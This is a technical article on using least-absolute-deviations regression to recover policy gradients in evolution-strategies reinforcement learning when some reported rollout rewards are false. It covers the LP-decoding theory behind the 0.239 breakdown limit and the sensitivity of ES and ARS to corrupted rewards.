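# Robust regression for policy gradients from corrupted rewards in derivative-free reinforcement learning

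## Learning a policy from total rewards alone

Derivative-free reinforcement learning trains a controller, often a robot's, by trial and error. Like other reinforcement learning, it aims to increase reward, a number that scores the controller's behaviour, but it uses only the total from each trial. It makes small random changes to the controller's parameters, runs each changed version, and estimates from the total rewards which way to move the parameters. The usual estimate is an average, so a few badly wrong totals can ruin it. Robust regression, a set of statistical methods for fitting equations to data containing gross errors, offers a way to recover the right direction despite them.

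### Policies, rollouts and total reward

A policy is the rule a controller uses to choose its next action from what it observes. For a legged robot, the observations might be joint angles and body tilt, and the actions might be motor commands. The policy is usually a neural network, and its weights, a vector θ of d real numbers, determine its behavior. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish. The controller receives a reward at each step, for instance for distance covered, and the rollout's total reward is the sum of these rewards.

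Two rollouts of the same policy seldom earn the same total reward, because the starting position, the ground and the sensor readings vary. The goal is therefore to maximise the expected total reward, F(θ), which averages over this variation. *Provably Robust Blackbox Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (Choromanski, Tang and colleagues, 2019) treats F as a black box, meaning that a physics simulator or the robot itself can supply a value at any chosen θ, but there is no known formula for the slope of F. Below, a measurement is the total reward reported for one rollout, whether or not that report is correct.

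Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which computes the derivative of an error with respect to every weight. Backpropagation cannot be used here because, as Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) point out in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, the calculation would have to run through the environment, whose rules the learner cannot inspect. F may also have jumps, for example where the policy chooses among a few discrete actions, and it has no derivative at a jump.

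The learner still needs the policy gradient ∇F(θ), the direction in parameter space in which expected total reward rises fastest. Algorithms called "policy gradient methods", such as PPO and TRPO, add randomness to the actions and estimate the gradient from the individual steps of a rollout. Derivative-free methods add randomness to the parameters instead and use only each rollout's total reward. Salimans and colleagues argue that this suits long tasks, because the variance of a simple step-by-step estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, while the variance of the parameter-based estimate does not.

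### One rollout, one equation

Suppose the learner adds a small vector z, a perturbation, to the parameters and runs the changed policy. If F is smooth near θ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

F(θ + z) = F(θ) + ∇F(θ)·z + remainder.

The dot product ∇F(θ)·z multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. How large the remainder can be depends on how sharply F curves. If the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, the remainder is at most λ‖z‖²/2, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. Halving the perturbation thus halves the dot product but cuts the bound on the remainder to a quarter, and for small z the remainder hardly matters. Subtracting F(θ) from both sides leaves

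F(θ + z) − F(θ) ≈ ∇F(θ)·z.

The learner chose z and so knows it exactly, and the left-hand side comes from measurements. Only the d entries of the gradient are unknown, so each rollout gives one noisy linear equation for the gradient. If the equations were exact, d of them in independent directions would determine the gradient. Any further equations are redundant, and this redundancy makes correction possible because a false measurement will generally be inconsistent with the others.

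However, perturbations cannot be arbitrarily small, because the rewards are themselves noisy. As z gets shorter, the change in reward that the learner is trying to detect becomes smaller than the noise.

### The basic evolution-strategies estimate

Evolution strategies (ES) reach the gradient by averaging. They draw each perturbation as z = σg, where the d entries of g are independent draws from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution and σ sets the scale. They then work with a blurred version of F, its Gaussian smoothing:

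F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σg)],

where E stands for the average over all draws of g. Blurring removes the jumps, so F_σ has a gradient even where F has none, and that gradient has a convenient form:

∇F_σ(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σg) g].

The right-hand side contains values of F and no derivatives. Replacing the exact average by an average over k draws g₁, …, g_k gives an estimate that rollouts can supply. Subtracting F(θ) from every value leaves the expectation as it was, because g averages to zero, and usually makes the estimate less erratic. The result is the basic ES estimate:

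(1/kσ) Σ (F(θ + σg_i) − F(θ)) g_i.

The learner weights each perturbation in proportion to the reward it gained or lost and adds the results. It then takes a small step along this sum and repeats with new perturbations.

This works because, by the Taylor expansion, each difference is approximately ∇F(θ)·σg_i, so the estimate is approximately the gradient multiplied by the matrix (1/k) Σ g_i g_iᵀ. For Gaussian draws, that matrix tends to the identity as k grows, so the estimate tends to the gradient. For moderate k, the matrix can be far from the identity, which distorts the estimate even when every reward is exact. The approximation also needs short perturbations, and the length of σg is about σ√d, so σ has to shrink as policies grow. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), which extends ES to models with billions of parameters, likewise proves that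 the ES update converges to the gradient for a broad class of objectives when σ shrinks faster than 1/√d.

### Least squares and least absolute deviations

Linear regression can also estimate the gradient from the same data. Let y_i be the measured difference F(θ + z_i) − F(θ). The regression finds the vector v that best fits the k equations y_i ≈ z_i·v together, and this v is the gradient estimate. The best fit depends on the choice of error measure. Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, Σ (y_i − z_i·v)², while least absolute deviations (LAD) minimises the sum of absolute errors, Σ |y_i − z_i·v|.

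d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, recall that the error bound of least squares, the noise variance times d/k, is optimal when the errors are independent and Gaussian, but that a small number of outliers can make its error arbitrarily large. Karmalkar and Price (2018), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, note that one outlier is enough. Because least squares squares the errors, an error ten times as large adds a hundred times as much to the loss, and the fit bends towards the worst point. Under LAD it adds only ten times as much, and the pull of a point on the fit does not grow with its distance. The mean and the median of a list of numbers differ in the same way.

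LAD is the older of the two and dates to Boscovich and Laplace in the eighteenth century. Statisticians have tended to pass it over as inefficient. According to Karmalkar and Price, it needs about 56% more samples than least squares to reach the same accuracy when the noise is purely Gaussian.

A policy with a single parameter shows the difference between least squares and LAD. Suppose the true gradient is 2 and the perturbations are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The true changes in reward are then −0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and both methods return 2. If the last change is reported as −100 instead of 0.6, least squares returns about −157, which has the wrong sign and is far too large in magnitude. LAD still returns exactly 2, and would do so for any value of that last report.

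### Where false rewards come from

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) point out that sensory errors and software bugs can make an agent observe higher or lower rewards than it should. In one of their examples, an agent comes to prefer states where a sensor error makes it observe the maximum reward although the true reward is small.

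If a simulator's friction differs slightly from the real robot's, nearly every total reward will be slightly off. Other faults affect only some rollouts but make their totals completely wrong. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a simulator counts a robot's attempt to insert a part as a success because the part reached the right depth, though it would not have held in a real fixture.

The third source is the computers that run the rollouts. ES divides easily among many machines, and in the scheme of Salimans and colleagues each worker sends back a single number per rollout. A compromised worker can send any number. Researchers in distributed computing call such machines Byzantine, and in the model of *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), where workers return whole gradients, a single one is enough to make ordinary averaging fail. False scores are not always sabotage. An abstract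 in *Evo\* 2023* (2024), a conference volume on evolutionary computation, models "cheater" nodes that skip the work and return an earlier candidate's score.

In all these cases the reward is corrupted but the perturbation stays reliable. Workers in the scheme of Salimans and colleagues share their random seeds, so anyone can reconstruct the perturbation behind each reported reward. This matters because LAD tolerates false values of y_i but, as Karmalkar and Price caution, not false values of z_i.

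### Kinds of corruption

The damage that a given number of false measurements can do depends on what the adversary knows when choosing them. The harshest assumption is an adaptive adversary, who sees all the perturbations before deciding which measurements to falsify and what values to report instead. In the one-parameter example, an adaptive adversary who can falsify two measurements would choose those at perturbations 0.2 and 0.3 and report changes of −60 and −90. Both reports fit a gradient of −300, which LAD then returns. Two false reports at −0.1 and 0.1 could not have moved the estimate from 2. Longer perturbations carry more weight in the sum that LAD minimizes, so an adversary who can see the perturbations will falsify the measurements at the long ones.

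This model also applies when no one corrupts the rewards on purpose. A simulator bug that rewards an odd movement will corrupt the rewards of exactly those rollouts whose perturbations produce the movement, so the locations of the errors depend on the perturbations, as they would if an adversary had chosen them.

Under fixed-support corruption, which rewards are corrupted is decided without knowledge of the perturbations, but the false values may depend on them. For example, an attacker might take over certain worker machines before the seeds are generated. Once the seeds exist, the attacker can compute every perturbation and choose false rewards accordingly, but can report them only from those machines.

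Symmetric random noise is milder still. A false value is as likely to lie above the truth as below it, however far away, so the errors tend to cancel in LAD much as they do in a median. An error vector fixed completely in advance, including its values, is hardly worse. d'Orsi and colleagues show how to convert this case into the symmetric one, essentially by flipping the sign of each equation at random. The flip leaves the distribution of a Gaussian perturbation unchanged and makes the error symmetric.

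Corruption is different from the small errors present in every measurement, such as the remainder in the Taylor expansion and the ordinary variation between rollouts. These small errors affect all k equations but have a limited size, whereas corruption affects only some equations and can be arbitrarily large. *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) treats the two together as "mixed" errors. It may be possible to remove the effect of corruption completely, but the small errors still leave a small error in the answer. The distinction is not always clear in practice. If a good policy trips once, its low total reward is a true measurement, but it may lie so far from F that the regression has to treat it as an outlier.

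### How much is too much

The corruption rate ρ is the share of the k measurements that may take arbitrary values. An estimator's breakdown point is the corruption rate above which its error can't be bounded. When the remaining measurements are exact, the term can also mean the rate above which an adversary can prevent exact recovery. Least squares has a breakdown point of zero. No method can have a breakdown point above one half against an adaptive adversary, because an adversary who corrupts a majority of the measurements can make them fit a different gradient perfectly, so that the true measurements look like the outliers.

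Dwork and colleagues found that, with Gaussian perturbations and enough measurements per parameter, the fraction of false measurements at which LAD can still recover the gradient depends on the kind of corruption. LAD withstands any rate below one half when the support of the corruption is fixed, and any rate below one when the noise is symmetric. Against an adaptive adversary, the limit is ρ*, about 0.239. Choromanski and colleagues rely on this limit when they claim that their method, Robust Blackbox Optimization (RBO), can recover policy gradients with up to 23% of the measurements arbitrarily corrupted.

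## Correcting false measurements by linear programming, 2005 to 2007

The limit of 0.239 comes from research on error-correcting codes and database privacy, where the same regression problem arises. In the coding version, a sender wants to transmit a vector x of d real numbers over an unreliable channel. The sender multiplies x by a k × d matrix A, with k larger than d, and transmits the k numbers in Ax. The receiver knows A and gets

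y = Ax + e.

The error vector e is zero wherever the channel worked and can take any value elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, x is the policy gradient, the rows of A are the perturbations, y holds the measured changes in reward, and e holds the errors in the false measurements.

### Decoding as a linear program

A receiver with unlimited computing time could search for the vector that satisfies as many of the k equations as possible. If A is Gaussian and r measurements are false, this search finds x whenever d + 2r ≤ k, so with many measurements per parameter it works even when almost half of the measurements are false. In general, however, problems of this kind are NP-hard, and no efficient method for them is known.

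Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, proposed using LAD instead, because it can take the form of a linear program, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear and which standard software solves efficiently. An absolute value is not linear, so the program introduces one extra "slack" variable t_i for each equation:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_k

subject to −t_i ≤ y_i − a_i·v ≤ t_i for i = 1, …, k.

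Here a_i is the i-th row of A, and the unknowns are the d entries of v and the k slack variables t_i. The two inequalities for each i force t_i to be at least |y_i − a_i·v|. Minimising the sum of the t_i makes each one equal to that value, so the v the program returns is the LAD estimate.

To find out when this estimate equals x, Candes and Tao multiplied y by a matrix F chosen so that FA = 0. This removes x and leaves Fy = Fe, so the task becomes finding an error vector with few nonzero entries. They proved that the linear program succeeds if every small group of columns of F is close to orthonormal, that is, nearly perpendicular and of nearly equal length. Gaussian matrices satisfy this condition, but only for corruption rates up to about 0.023% with two measurements per parameter and 0.036% with four.

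The method did far better in their experiments. They placed errors at random positions, gave them random Gaussian values, and ran 100 trials for each setting. With k = 2d, LAD recovered x in every trial as long as no more than about 17% of the measurements were false, and with k = 4d the limit was about 34%. In a 2005 follow-up, *Error Correction via Linear Programming*, Candes, Rudelson and colleagues found similar breakdowns at 15% and 35%. They could still prove recovery only for error rates of the order of one in a few thousand, and they posed the exact threshold as "an interesting challenge".

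### Wrong answers from a database

Dwork and colleagues solved this problem in 2007, for large k/d, while studying the privacy of statistical databases. Suppose a database holds one secret bit for each of d people, and a curator answers questions about weighted sums of the bits, adding noise to protect individuals. Dinur and Nissim had shown that if all the answers are accurate to within an error well below √d, an attacker who asks enough random questions can reconstruct nearly all the bits by linear programming.

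Dwork and colleagues then asked whether the curator could protect the data by answering some questions with arbitrary falsehoods. Here the curator corresponds to the corrupting adversary, and the attacker to the receiver. They found that false answers give no real protection if they make up less than 23.9% of the total and the others are reasonably accurate. The attacker solves the linear program with the added constraint that every entry of v lies between 0 and 1, and then rounds each entry to 0 or 1.

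Their theorem for the case without small errors is as follows. For any ρ below ρ* there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, if k ≥ c₁d and d is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − exp(−c₂d) over the draw of a random Gaussian matrix A, LAD recovers every x exactly despite any error vector with at most ρk nonzero entries. A single draw of A works for all x and all such error vectors at once, so the guarantee holds even if the adversary sees A before choosing the errors.

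### One parameter: a weighted median

With one parameter, A is a column of k numbers g₁, …, g_k, and each measurement gives its own estimate of x, the slope y_i/g_i. Since

|y_i − g_i v| = |g_i| · |y_i/g_i − v|,

LAD minimises a weighted sum of distances from v to these slopes, where measurement i has weight |g_i|. The solution is the weighted median, the point with no more than half of the total weight on either side.

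Every clean measurement has slope x. If the clean measurements carry more than half of the total weight, the weighted median is x, however far away the false slopes lie. If the false measurements carry more than half, the adversary can give them all the same slope, and the median becomes that slope.

This explains the earlier example with perturbations −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, whose total weight is 0.9. False reports at 0.2 and 0.3 determine the answer because their combined weight is 0.5, more than half the total. False reports at −0.1 and 0.1 have a combined weight of only 0.2.

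### Many parameters: the core step

The same comparison of weights decides the matter in any number of dimensions. Let T be the set of false measurements, and suppose that LAD returns x + z for some nonzero vector z. At the true x, the absolute error is zero for each clean measurement and |e_i| for each false one. At x + z, it is |(Az)_i| for each clean measurement. For each false one it is |e_i − (Az)_i|, which by the triangle inequality is at least |e_i| − |(Az)_i|. Moving from x to x + z therefore raises the sum of absolute errors by at least

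Σ_{i not in T} |(Az)_i| − Σ_{i in T} |(Az)_i|.

LAD can return x + z instead of x only if the sum of absolute residuals is no larger at x + z. So LAD can fail only if, for some direction z, the absolute values of the corrupted entries of Az sum to at least as much as those of the clean entries. This condition does not involve the error vector e, so the size of the false values does not matter.

Wang, Xu and Tang (2010), in *The Limits of Error Correction with lp Decoding*, state that LAD recovers every x from every set of up to ρk errors if and only if the clean entries outweigh the corrupted ones for every nonzero z and every choice of ρk positions.

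### Where 0.239 comes from

If the rows of A are Gaussian, then for any fixed direction z of length 1, the entries of Az are independent standard normal numbers. An adversary who sees A will corrupt the ρk entries with the largest absolute values. The question is then how many of the largest absolute values it takes to make up half of their total over all entries.

The absolute value of a standard normal number has density √(2/π) e^{−u²/2} for u ≥ 0. The values above a cutoff t contribute to the average absolute value

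√(2/π) ∫_t^∞ u e^{−u²/2} du = √(2/π) e^{−t²/2}.

At t = 0 this is the whole average, √(2/π), or about 0.80. The part above t is half of the whole when e^{−t²/2} = 1/2, which gives the cutoff

x* = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.177.

(This x* is a number and has nothing to do with the vector x.) The share of values beyond the cutoff, on both sides of zero, is

ρ* = 2(1 − Φ(1.177)) ≈ 0.239,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The largest 23.9% of the entries thus weigh as much as the remaining 76.1%, because they are on average about three times as large. If all entries had the same size, the limit would be one half.

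Dwork and colleagues derive the cutoff from the same half-mass condition but print the last step as ρ* = 1 − F⁻¹(x*), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the absolute value. This must be a misprint for 1 − F(x*), since F⁻¹ takes a probability and x* ≈ 1.177 is greater than 1. Their numerical value for ρ* is correct. Wang and colleagues give the right formula, and the closed form with √(2 ln 2) appears in the later proof by Karmalkar and Price.

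### All directions at once

The calculation so far concerns one direction and an infinite sample. In a finite sample, the largest ρk entries may carry more of the total than expected. Dwork and colleagues show that if ρ is below ρ*, the probability that these entries carry at least half of the expected total is at most e^{−ck}, for some constant c > 0 that depends on ρ. This holds because no single entry has much influence on the sum, so a large deviation requires many entries to be unusual together.

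The adversary needs only one bad direction, however, and there are infinitely many directions, so the proof cannot simply add up their probabilities of failure. Instead, it first considers a finite "net" of directions, chosen so that every direction lies within a small distance γ of some point in the net. A net with fewer than (1 + 2/γ)^d points is enough, or 21^d when γ = 0.1. The probability that any of these points is bad is at most their number times e^{−ck}. If k is a large enough multiple of d, then as d increases e^{−ck} shrinks faster than the number of points grows, so all the points are good with overwhelming probability.

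The last step extends the result to the directions between the points. Any unit vector z is a net point plus a remainder of length at most γ. The remainder is itself a scaled net point plus a remainder of length at most γ², and so on, which gives

z = v₀ + γ₁v₁ + γ₂v₂ + …, with γ_j ≤ γ^j.

Each v_j is in the net, so the proof already bounds the entries of Av_j. The corrections form a geometric series whose sum is less than the margin at v₀ when γ is small enough. So for every z and every set of ρk positions, the clean entries outweigh the corrupted ones by at least μk‖z‖, where μ > 0 depends only on ρ. LAD then recovers x exactly, by the core step.

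### An attack above the limit

Above ρ*, the adversary can turn the argument around. Suppose the adversary wants LAD to return some other vector x′. The attack has three steps:

1. Compute Az for z = x′ − x.
2. Select the ρk measurements at which |(Az)_i| is largest.
3. Add (Az)_i to each of them, so that they report exactly what they would if x′ were the true vector.

The errors at x′ lie only in the clean measurements, while those at x lie only in the selected ones. Since ρ exceeds ρ*, the selected entries carry more than half of the total weight, so x′ has the smaller sum of absolute errors and LAD does not return x. Dwork and colleagues state the stronger result that LAD returns x′, which means the adversary can choose the answer.

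The adversary can make LAD return −x without using large false values, by reversing the sign of the measurements with the largest true values. In a policy-gradient problem with enough measurements per parameter, reversing the largest quarter of the reward changes would reverse the estimated gradient. An adversary that doesn't know x can still do damage, because adding (Az)_i for any chosen z shifts the LAD estimate by z.

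Karmalkar and Price ran a version of this attack with one parameter, a true value of 100 and 1,000 measurements. They set the largest measurements to zero, as if the true value were zero, and gradually increased the share they corrupted. Exact recovery began to fail when that share reached about 0.239, as the theory predicts.

### Adversaries who see less

The attack works because the adversary can pick the heaviest entries of Az. Under fixed-support corruption, the adversary cannot do this because it chooses the set T without seeing A. For any given z, the entries of Az in T are then an ordinary sample, and their share of the total weight is close to ρ. The clean entries outweigh them whenever ρ is below one half. The adversary may still choose the false values after seeing A, because the core step holds for any values.

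The limit rises again if the adversary cannot match the signs of the errors to the perturbations. When LAD moves from x to x + z, the absolute error of a false measurement can shrink only if e_i and (Az)_i have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, it grows by |(Az)_i|, as it does for a clean measurement. With symmetric random noise both cases are equally likely, so the effects of the false measurements largely cancel, and the clean ones determine the result at any corruption rate below one. The clean measurements must still outweigh a remainder of order √k, so the required number of measurements grows as the clean share shrinks.

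The proof of this result by Dwork and colleagues assumes only that each error is positive with probability at most one half and negative with probability at most one half, so the noise does not have to be symmetric in size. Wang and colleagues report the same limit of one for errors whose positions and signs are fixed in advance. In that case the random signs come from the Gaussian matrix instead of the noise.

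### Random signs instead of Gaussian numbers

The value 0.239 is specific to Gaussian matrices. If each entry of A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the distribution of the entries of Az depends on z. When z is spread evenly over many coordinates, each entry of Az is a sum of many small random terms and is approximately Gaussian, so the limit for that direction is close to 0.239. The limit can be lower when z has only a few nonzero coordinates, and the adversary can choose the direction with the lowest limit.

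For example, if a direction z has six equal nonzero entries, each entry of Az is proportional to a sum of six random signs. Over the 64 possible sign patterns, the absolute values of these sums add up to 120. The 14 patterns with an absolute sum of 4 or 6 contribute 60, half the total. LAD can therefore fail at any rate above 14/64, or about 0.219.

Dwork and colleagues give a slightly weaker bound of 0.226 from a similar example. They print its direction as (1.1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), but that vector would give 0.268. With one entry fewer, it gives the stated 0.226. They also prove that the limit for random signs is above zero but do not determine its exact value. Between that limit and 0.239, LAD can still give a wrong answer, but when the clean measurements are exact, any error is concentrated in a few coordinates. This hardly matters for the privacy attack, because the attacker gets all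 but a constant number of the bits right.

### Why experiments had suggested a higher limit

In the experiments of 2004 and 2005, LAD succeeded with up to 35% of the measurements false, well above ρ*. Dwork and colleagues suggest that the difference probably arose because the errors in those experiments did not depend on A. Random errors do not concentrate on the heaviest entries, and their signs favour no direction. The experiments therefore tested something close to symmetric noise, for which the limit approaches one as the number of measurements per parameter grows.

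Donoho and Tanner (2006), in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization*, had already calculated separate thresholds for random and malicious errors. They express the thresholds as shares of k − d. Converted to shares of all k measurements, and with the limits for very large k/d added, they are:

| Measurements per parameter | Random errors | Malicious errors |
|---|---|---|
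| 2 | 19% | at least 4.5% |
| 4 | 40% | at least 8.8% |
| 10 | 61% | at least 12.6% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 23.9% |

The experimental results of 15% to 17% with two measurements per parameter, and 34% to 35% with four, are just below the thresholds for random errors, as one would expect from fairly small problems in which the experimenters looked for the rate at which recovery never failed. The figures for malicious errors are lower bounds, so they left open whether the true limit was higher. According to Dwork and colleagues, the bound behind these figures rises only to 16.8% as k/d grows.

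Dwork and colleagues also mention an experiment by Donoho in which LAD withstood an error rate of nearly 0.3 with two measurements per parameter. That is more than the 19% in the table, even though the errors were random, probably because the figure is a share of k − d, which would be about 15% of all measurements.

### Small errors in the clean measurements

So far the clean measurements have been exact. Suppose instead that each may be off by up to α. In the core step, such an error can change the comparison between x and x + z by at most 2α per clean measurement. If LAD returns x + z, the clean entries of Az can therefore outweigh the corrupted ones by at most 2α(1 − ρ)k. But below ρ* they outweigh them by at least μk‖z‖. Together these give

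‖z‖ ≤ 2α(1 − ρ)/μ.

The error in the answer is thus at most a constant times α, and this bound does not depend on the number of parameters or the size of the false values. The earlier bound of Candes and colleagues grew with √k. The constant depends on ρ, because the margin μ shrinks to zero as ρ approaches ρ*. For standard Gaussian rows and very many measurements, the bound is 2.5α when no measurement is false, 4.7α when 10% are false and 17α when 20% are. For perturbations of scale σ, the bound on the error of the gradient is multiplied by 1/σ.

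Karmalkar and Price give a bound that depends on the average of the small errors instead of the largest, which is better when a few clean measurements are much less accurate than the others. They also show that LAD cannot improve on this bound by more than a constant factor if an adversary chooses the small errors. More measurements do not help in that case, although they would if the small errors were independent and averaged out.

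*Highly robust error correction by convex programming* (Candes and Randall, 2006), written independently of the work by Dwork and colleagues, handles the same mixture of large and small errors with a modified linear program. The program adds a variable for the small error in each measurement, limits its size to a chosen λ, and minimises the sum of the absolute errors that remain.

### The number of measurements

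The theorem requires k ≥ c₁d, and c₁ becomes very large near the limit. Dwork and colleagues note that in their proof it grows approximately as

2π/(ρ* − ρ)³.

Halving the distance between the corruption rate ρ and ρ* therefore multiplies the required number of measurements by eight. Taken literally, the formula gives about 2,300 measurements per parameter at a corruption rate of 10%, 106,000 at 20% and 8.5 million at 23%. The later proof by Karmalkar and Price requires a number of measurements proportional to d/(ρ* − ρ)², so halving the distance only quadruples it, but they do not give the constant.

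Both numbers are sufficient, but LAD may need far fewer measurements. At a corruption rate of 8.8%, the formula of Dwork and colleagues gives about 1,800 measurements per parameter, whereas Donoho and Tanner guarantee recovery from malicious errors at about that rate with four measurements per parameter. But even by Donoho and Tanner's figures, four or ten measurements per parameter are not known to be enough for a rate near 23.9%, which is the limit only when k is a very large multiple of d. Dwork and colleagues left open how the tolerable rate depends on k/d when k/d is smaller.

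## Evolution strategies in robot control and their weakness to false rewards, 2017 to 2018

Derivative-free reinforcement learning developed separately from the theory of error correction, and its standard methods average the measurements instead of fitting a regression to them. Evolution strategies (ES) were already decades old when Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI applied them to robot control in 2017. The team trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to move simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and compared the results with those of trust region policy optimization (TRPO).

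On all six tasks, ES reached the score that TRPO had achieved after 5 million time steps. On Swimmer, a chain of links that moves through a fluid, ES needed 0.3 times as many steps as TRPO. On Hopper and Walker2d, a one-legged and a two-legged robot, it needed seven to eight times as many. ES made up for the extra steps by running on many processors in parallel. Training Humanoid, a simulated human figure, to walk took about 11 hours on 18 processor cores, but 10 minutes on 1,440.

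### Augmented Random Search

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, asked how simple such a method could be. Their Augmented Random Search (ARS) trains a linear policy, which multiplies the observations by a matrix to get the actions. For each of k random directions g_i, ARS measures the total rewards r_i⁺ and r_i⁻ of the policies θ + σg_i and θ − σg_i. It then moves θ along the sum of (r_i⁺ − r_i⁻)g_i. Salimans and colleagues had also used mirrored pairs of perturbations.

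ARS refines this basic search in up to three ways. It divides each step by the standard deviation of the rewards, rescales the observations to comparable ranges, and in some versions keeps only the directions with the highest rewards.

The table shows how many million time steps each method needed to match TRPO's score after 5 million steps.

| Task | ES | ARS | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1.39 | 0.06 | 4.59 |
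| HalfCheetah | 2.88 | 0.59 | 5.00 |
| Hopper | 31.6 | 2.00 | 4.56 |
| Walker2d | 37.9 | 8.14 | 4.81 |

ARS also needed less processor time to reach a reward of 6,000 on Humanoid. It used 12 to 17 hours, depending on the machine, while ES used 197 to 240 hours. On one machine with 48 processors, the median training time for ARS was 21 minutes.

The table's ARS figures are averages over three random seeds, with settings tuned to each task. When Mania and colleagues repeated the training with 100 seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. They conclude in the conference version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), that the usual assessments on these benchmarks are too optimistic. Even the 100-seed test used only the simulator's true rewards.

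### The effect of one false reward

Suppose that the reported reward of one rollout is wrong by δ. This shifts the basic ES estimate by

δg_i/(kσ).

Since g_i is about √d long, the length of the shift is about |δ|√d/(kσ). It grows in proportion to the error, without limit.

For a small policy with d = 253 parameters, k = 100 perturbations, σ = 0.1 and an error of δ = 1,000, the shift has a length of about 1,590. With a step size of 0.01, it moves the parameters by 15.9, ten times the length of a perturbation. The measurements give almost no information about F at that distance, so the new policy may be useless.

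An error of 1,000 is not extreme, because Humanoid's reward function gives 5 points for each time step the robot stays upright. A simulator that wrongly registers a fall 200 steps before the end of a rollout would cause an error of that size.

If the error is independent of the perturbation, the shift has a random direction, and such shifts cancel on average over many updates. But a single shift may ruin the policy before that happens. An adaptive adversary can also make every shift point in the same direction.

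The estimate is even more sensitive to the measurement of the unperturbed policy, because it subtracts F(θ) from all k rewards. An error of δ in that measurement shifts the estimate about √k times as far, or 15,900 in the example. Mirrored pairs avoid this problem because they do not use F(θ), but an error of δ in one of their n total rollouts still shifts the estimate by |δ|√d/(nσ).

### The choice of σ

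Larger perturbations reduce the effect of false rewards because σ is in the denominator, but they also increase the distortion from the curvature of F.

Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, calculate this trade-off for several methods. The simplest is finite differences, which perturbs one parameter at a time. If every measurement is off by at most α, and the gradient changes by at most λ times the distance moved, the error of the estimated gradient is at most

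√d (λσ/2 + 2α/σ).

The first term is the bias due to curvature, and the second is the amplified measurement error. Making σ ten times smaller divides the first term by ten but multiplies the second by ten. The bound is smallest at σ = 2√(α/λ), where it equals 2√(dλα). Mirrored pairs allow a better compromise if F is smooth enough, because their bias is proportional to σ² instead of σ.

Berahas and colleagues find a similar trade-off for the Gaussian perturbations of ES, but an accurate gradient requires many more measurements. The number grows at least in proportion to d, and in their simulations it is well above the d perturbations that finite differences need.

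No choice of σ solves the problem of false rewards. If α has to cover a false reward of 1,000 instead of ordinary errors of 1, the best σ and the bound on the error both become about 32 times as large. Very small perturbations fail even without false rewards. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), which tuned language models with ES, smaller perturbations more often produced an improved model, but training made much less progress because noise hid the differences between perturbations.

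### Dividing by the standard deviation

Mania and colleagues divide the update steps by the standard deviation of the rewards because this deviation grows during training. Even once Humanoid earns high rewards, some perturbations make it fall early, so the rewards vary widely. Without the division, the steps after 300 updates would have been about a thousand times as long as at the start.

The division also limits how far a false reward can move the policy, but it cannot correct the direction of the step, since it scales all contributions by the same factor. Suppose 100 true rewards have a standard deviation of 10, and one is then misreported as 1,000 too high. The standard deviation rises to about 100, so the contribution of every correct reward shrinks to a tenth of its size. The false reward lies about ten standard deviations above the mean, and would still do so if the error were a million,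 because one value among k can never lie more than √(k − 1) standard deviations from their mean.

Dailey and colleagues split an ES update with standardised rewards into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. If F is linear and the step size is 1, the part along the gradient has an average length of 1 and the perpendicular part a length of about √((d − 1)/k), or 1.6 in the example with 253 parameters. The single false reward reduces the part along the gradient to about 0.1, so the step makes only a tenth of the normal progress. The step is still nearly as long as normal because the perpendicular part stays at about 1.6, though that part now comes almost entirely from the false reward.

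Standardising rewards has a related weakness when the true differences between them are tiny. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, with only two rewards, the standardised values depend on which reward is higher but not on the gap between them. A meaningless difference then moves the parameters as far as a large one.

### Keeping only the best directions

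Some versions of ARS sort the directions by the better of their two rewards and use only the best b. With true rewards, this reduced the rollouts needed on Walker2d from 89,600 to 24,000, and on the four-legged Ant from about 60,500 to 20,800. Mania and colleagues reason that the update then averages over directions that obtained high rewards, but caution that the effect lacks a theoretical analysis.

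A falsely high reward is almost certain to pass this filter. It also has more influence on the update, which now averages over b directions instead of k. On HalfCheetah, for example, ARS used the best 4 of 32 directions. Four very high false rewards in different pairs would displace all the uncorrupted directions, although they make up only 6% of the 64 measurements.

Falsely low rewards can also pass the filter, because it uses only the better reward in each pair. A direction with one good reward and one falsely low one may be kept, and the large false difference between them then enters the update. In the 2019 tests by Choromanski and colleagues, which corrupted a fifth of the measurements, ARS failed to learn Swimmer but almost matched RBO on HalfCheetah with a linear policy.

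### Replacing rewards by ranks

Salimans and colleagues instead based the weights only on the ranks of the rewards, to remove the influence of outliers. A common formula, given in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026), assigns the weight j/k − 1/2 to the j-th lowest of k rewards, so the weights run from about −1/2 for the worst reward to 1/2 for the best.

*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) had already recommended using ranks instead of raw rewards, because extreme rewards distort the gradient estimate, which can make the search settle too early or become numerically unstable.

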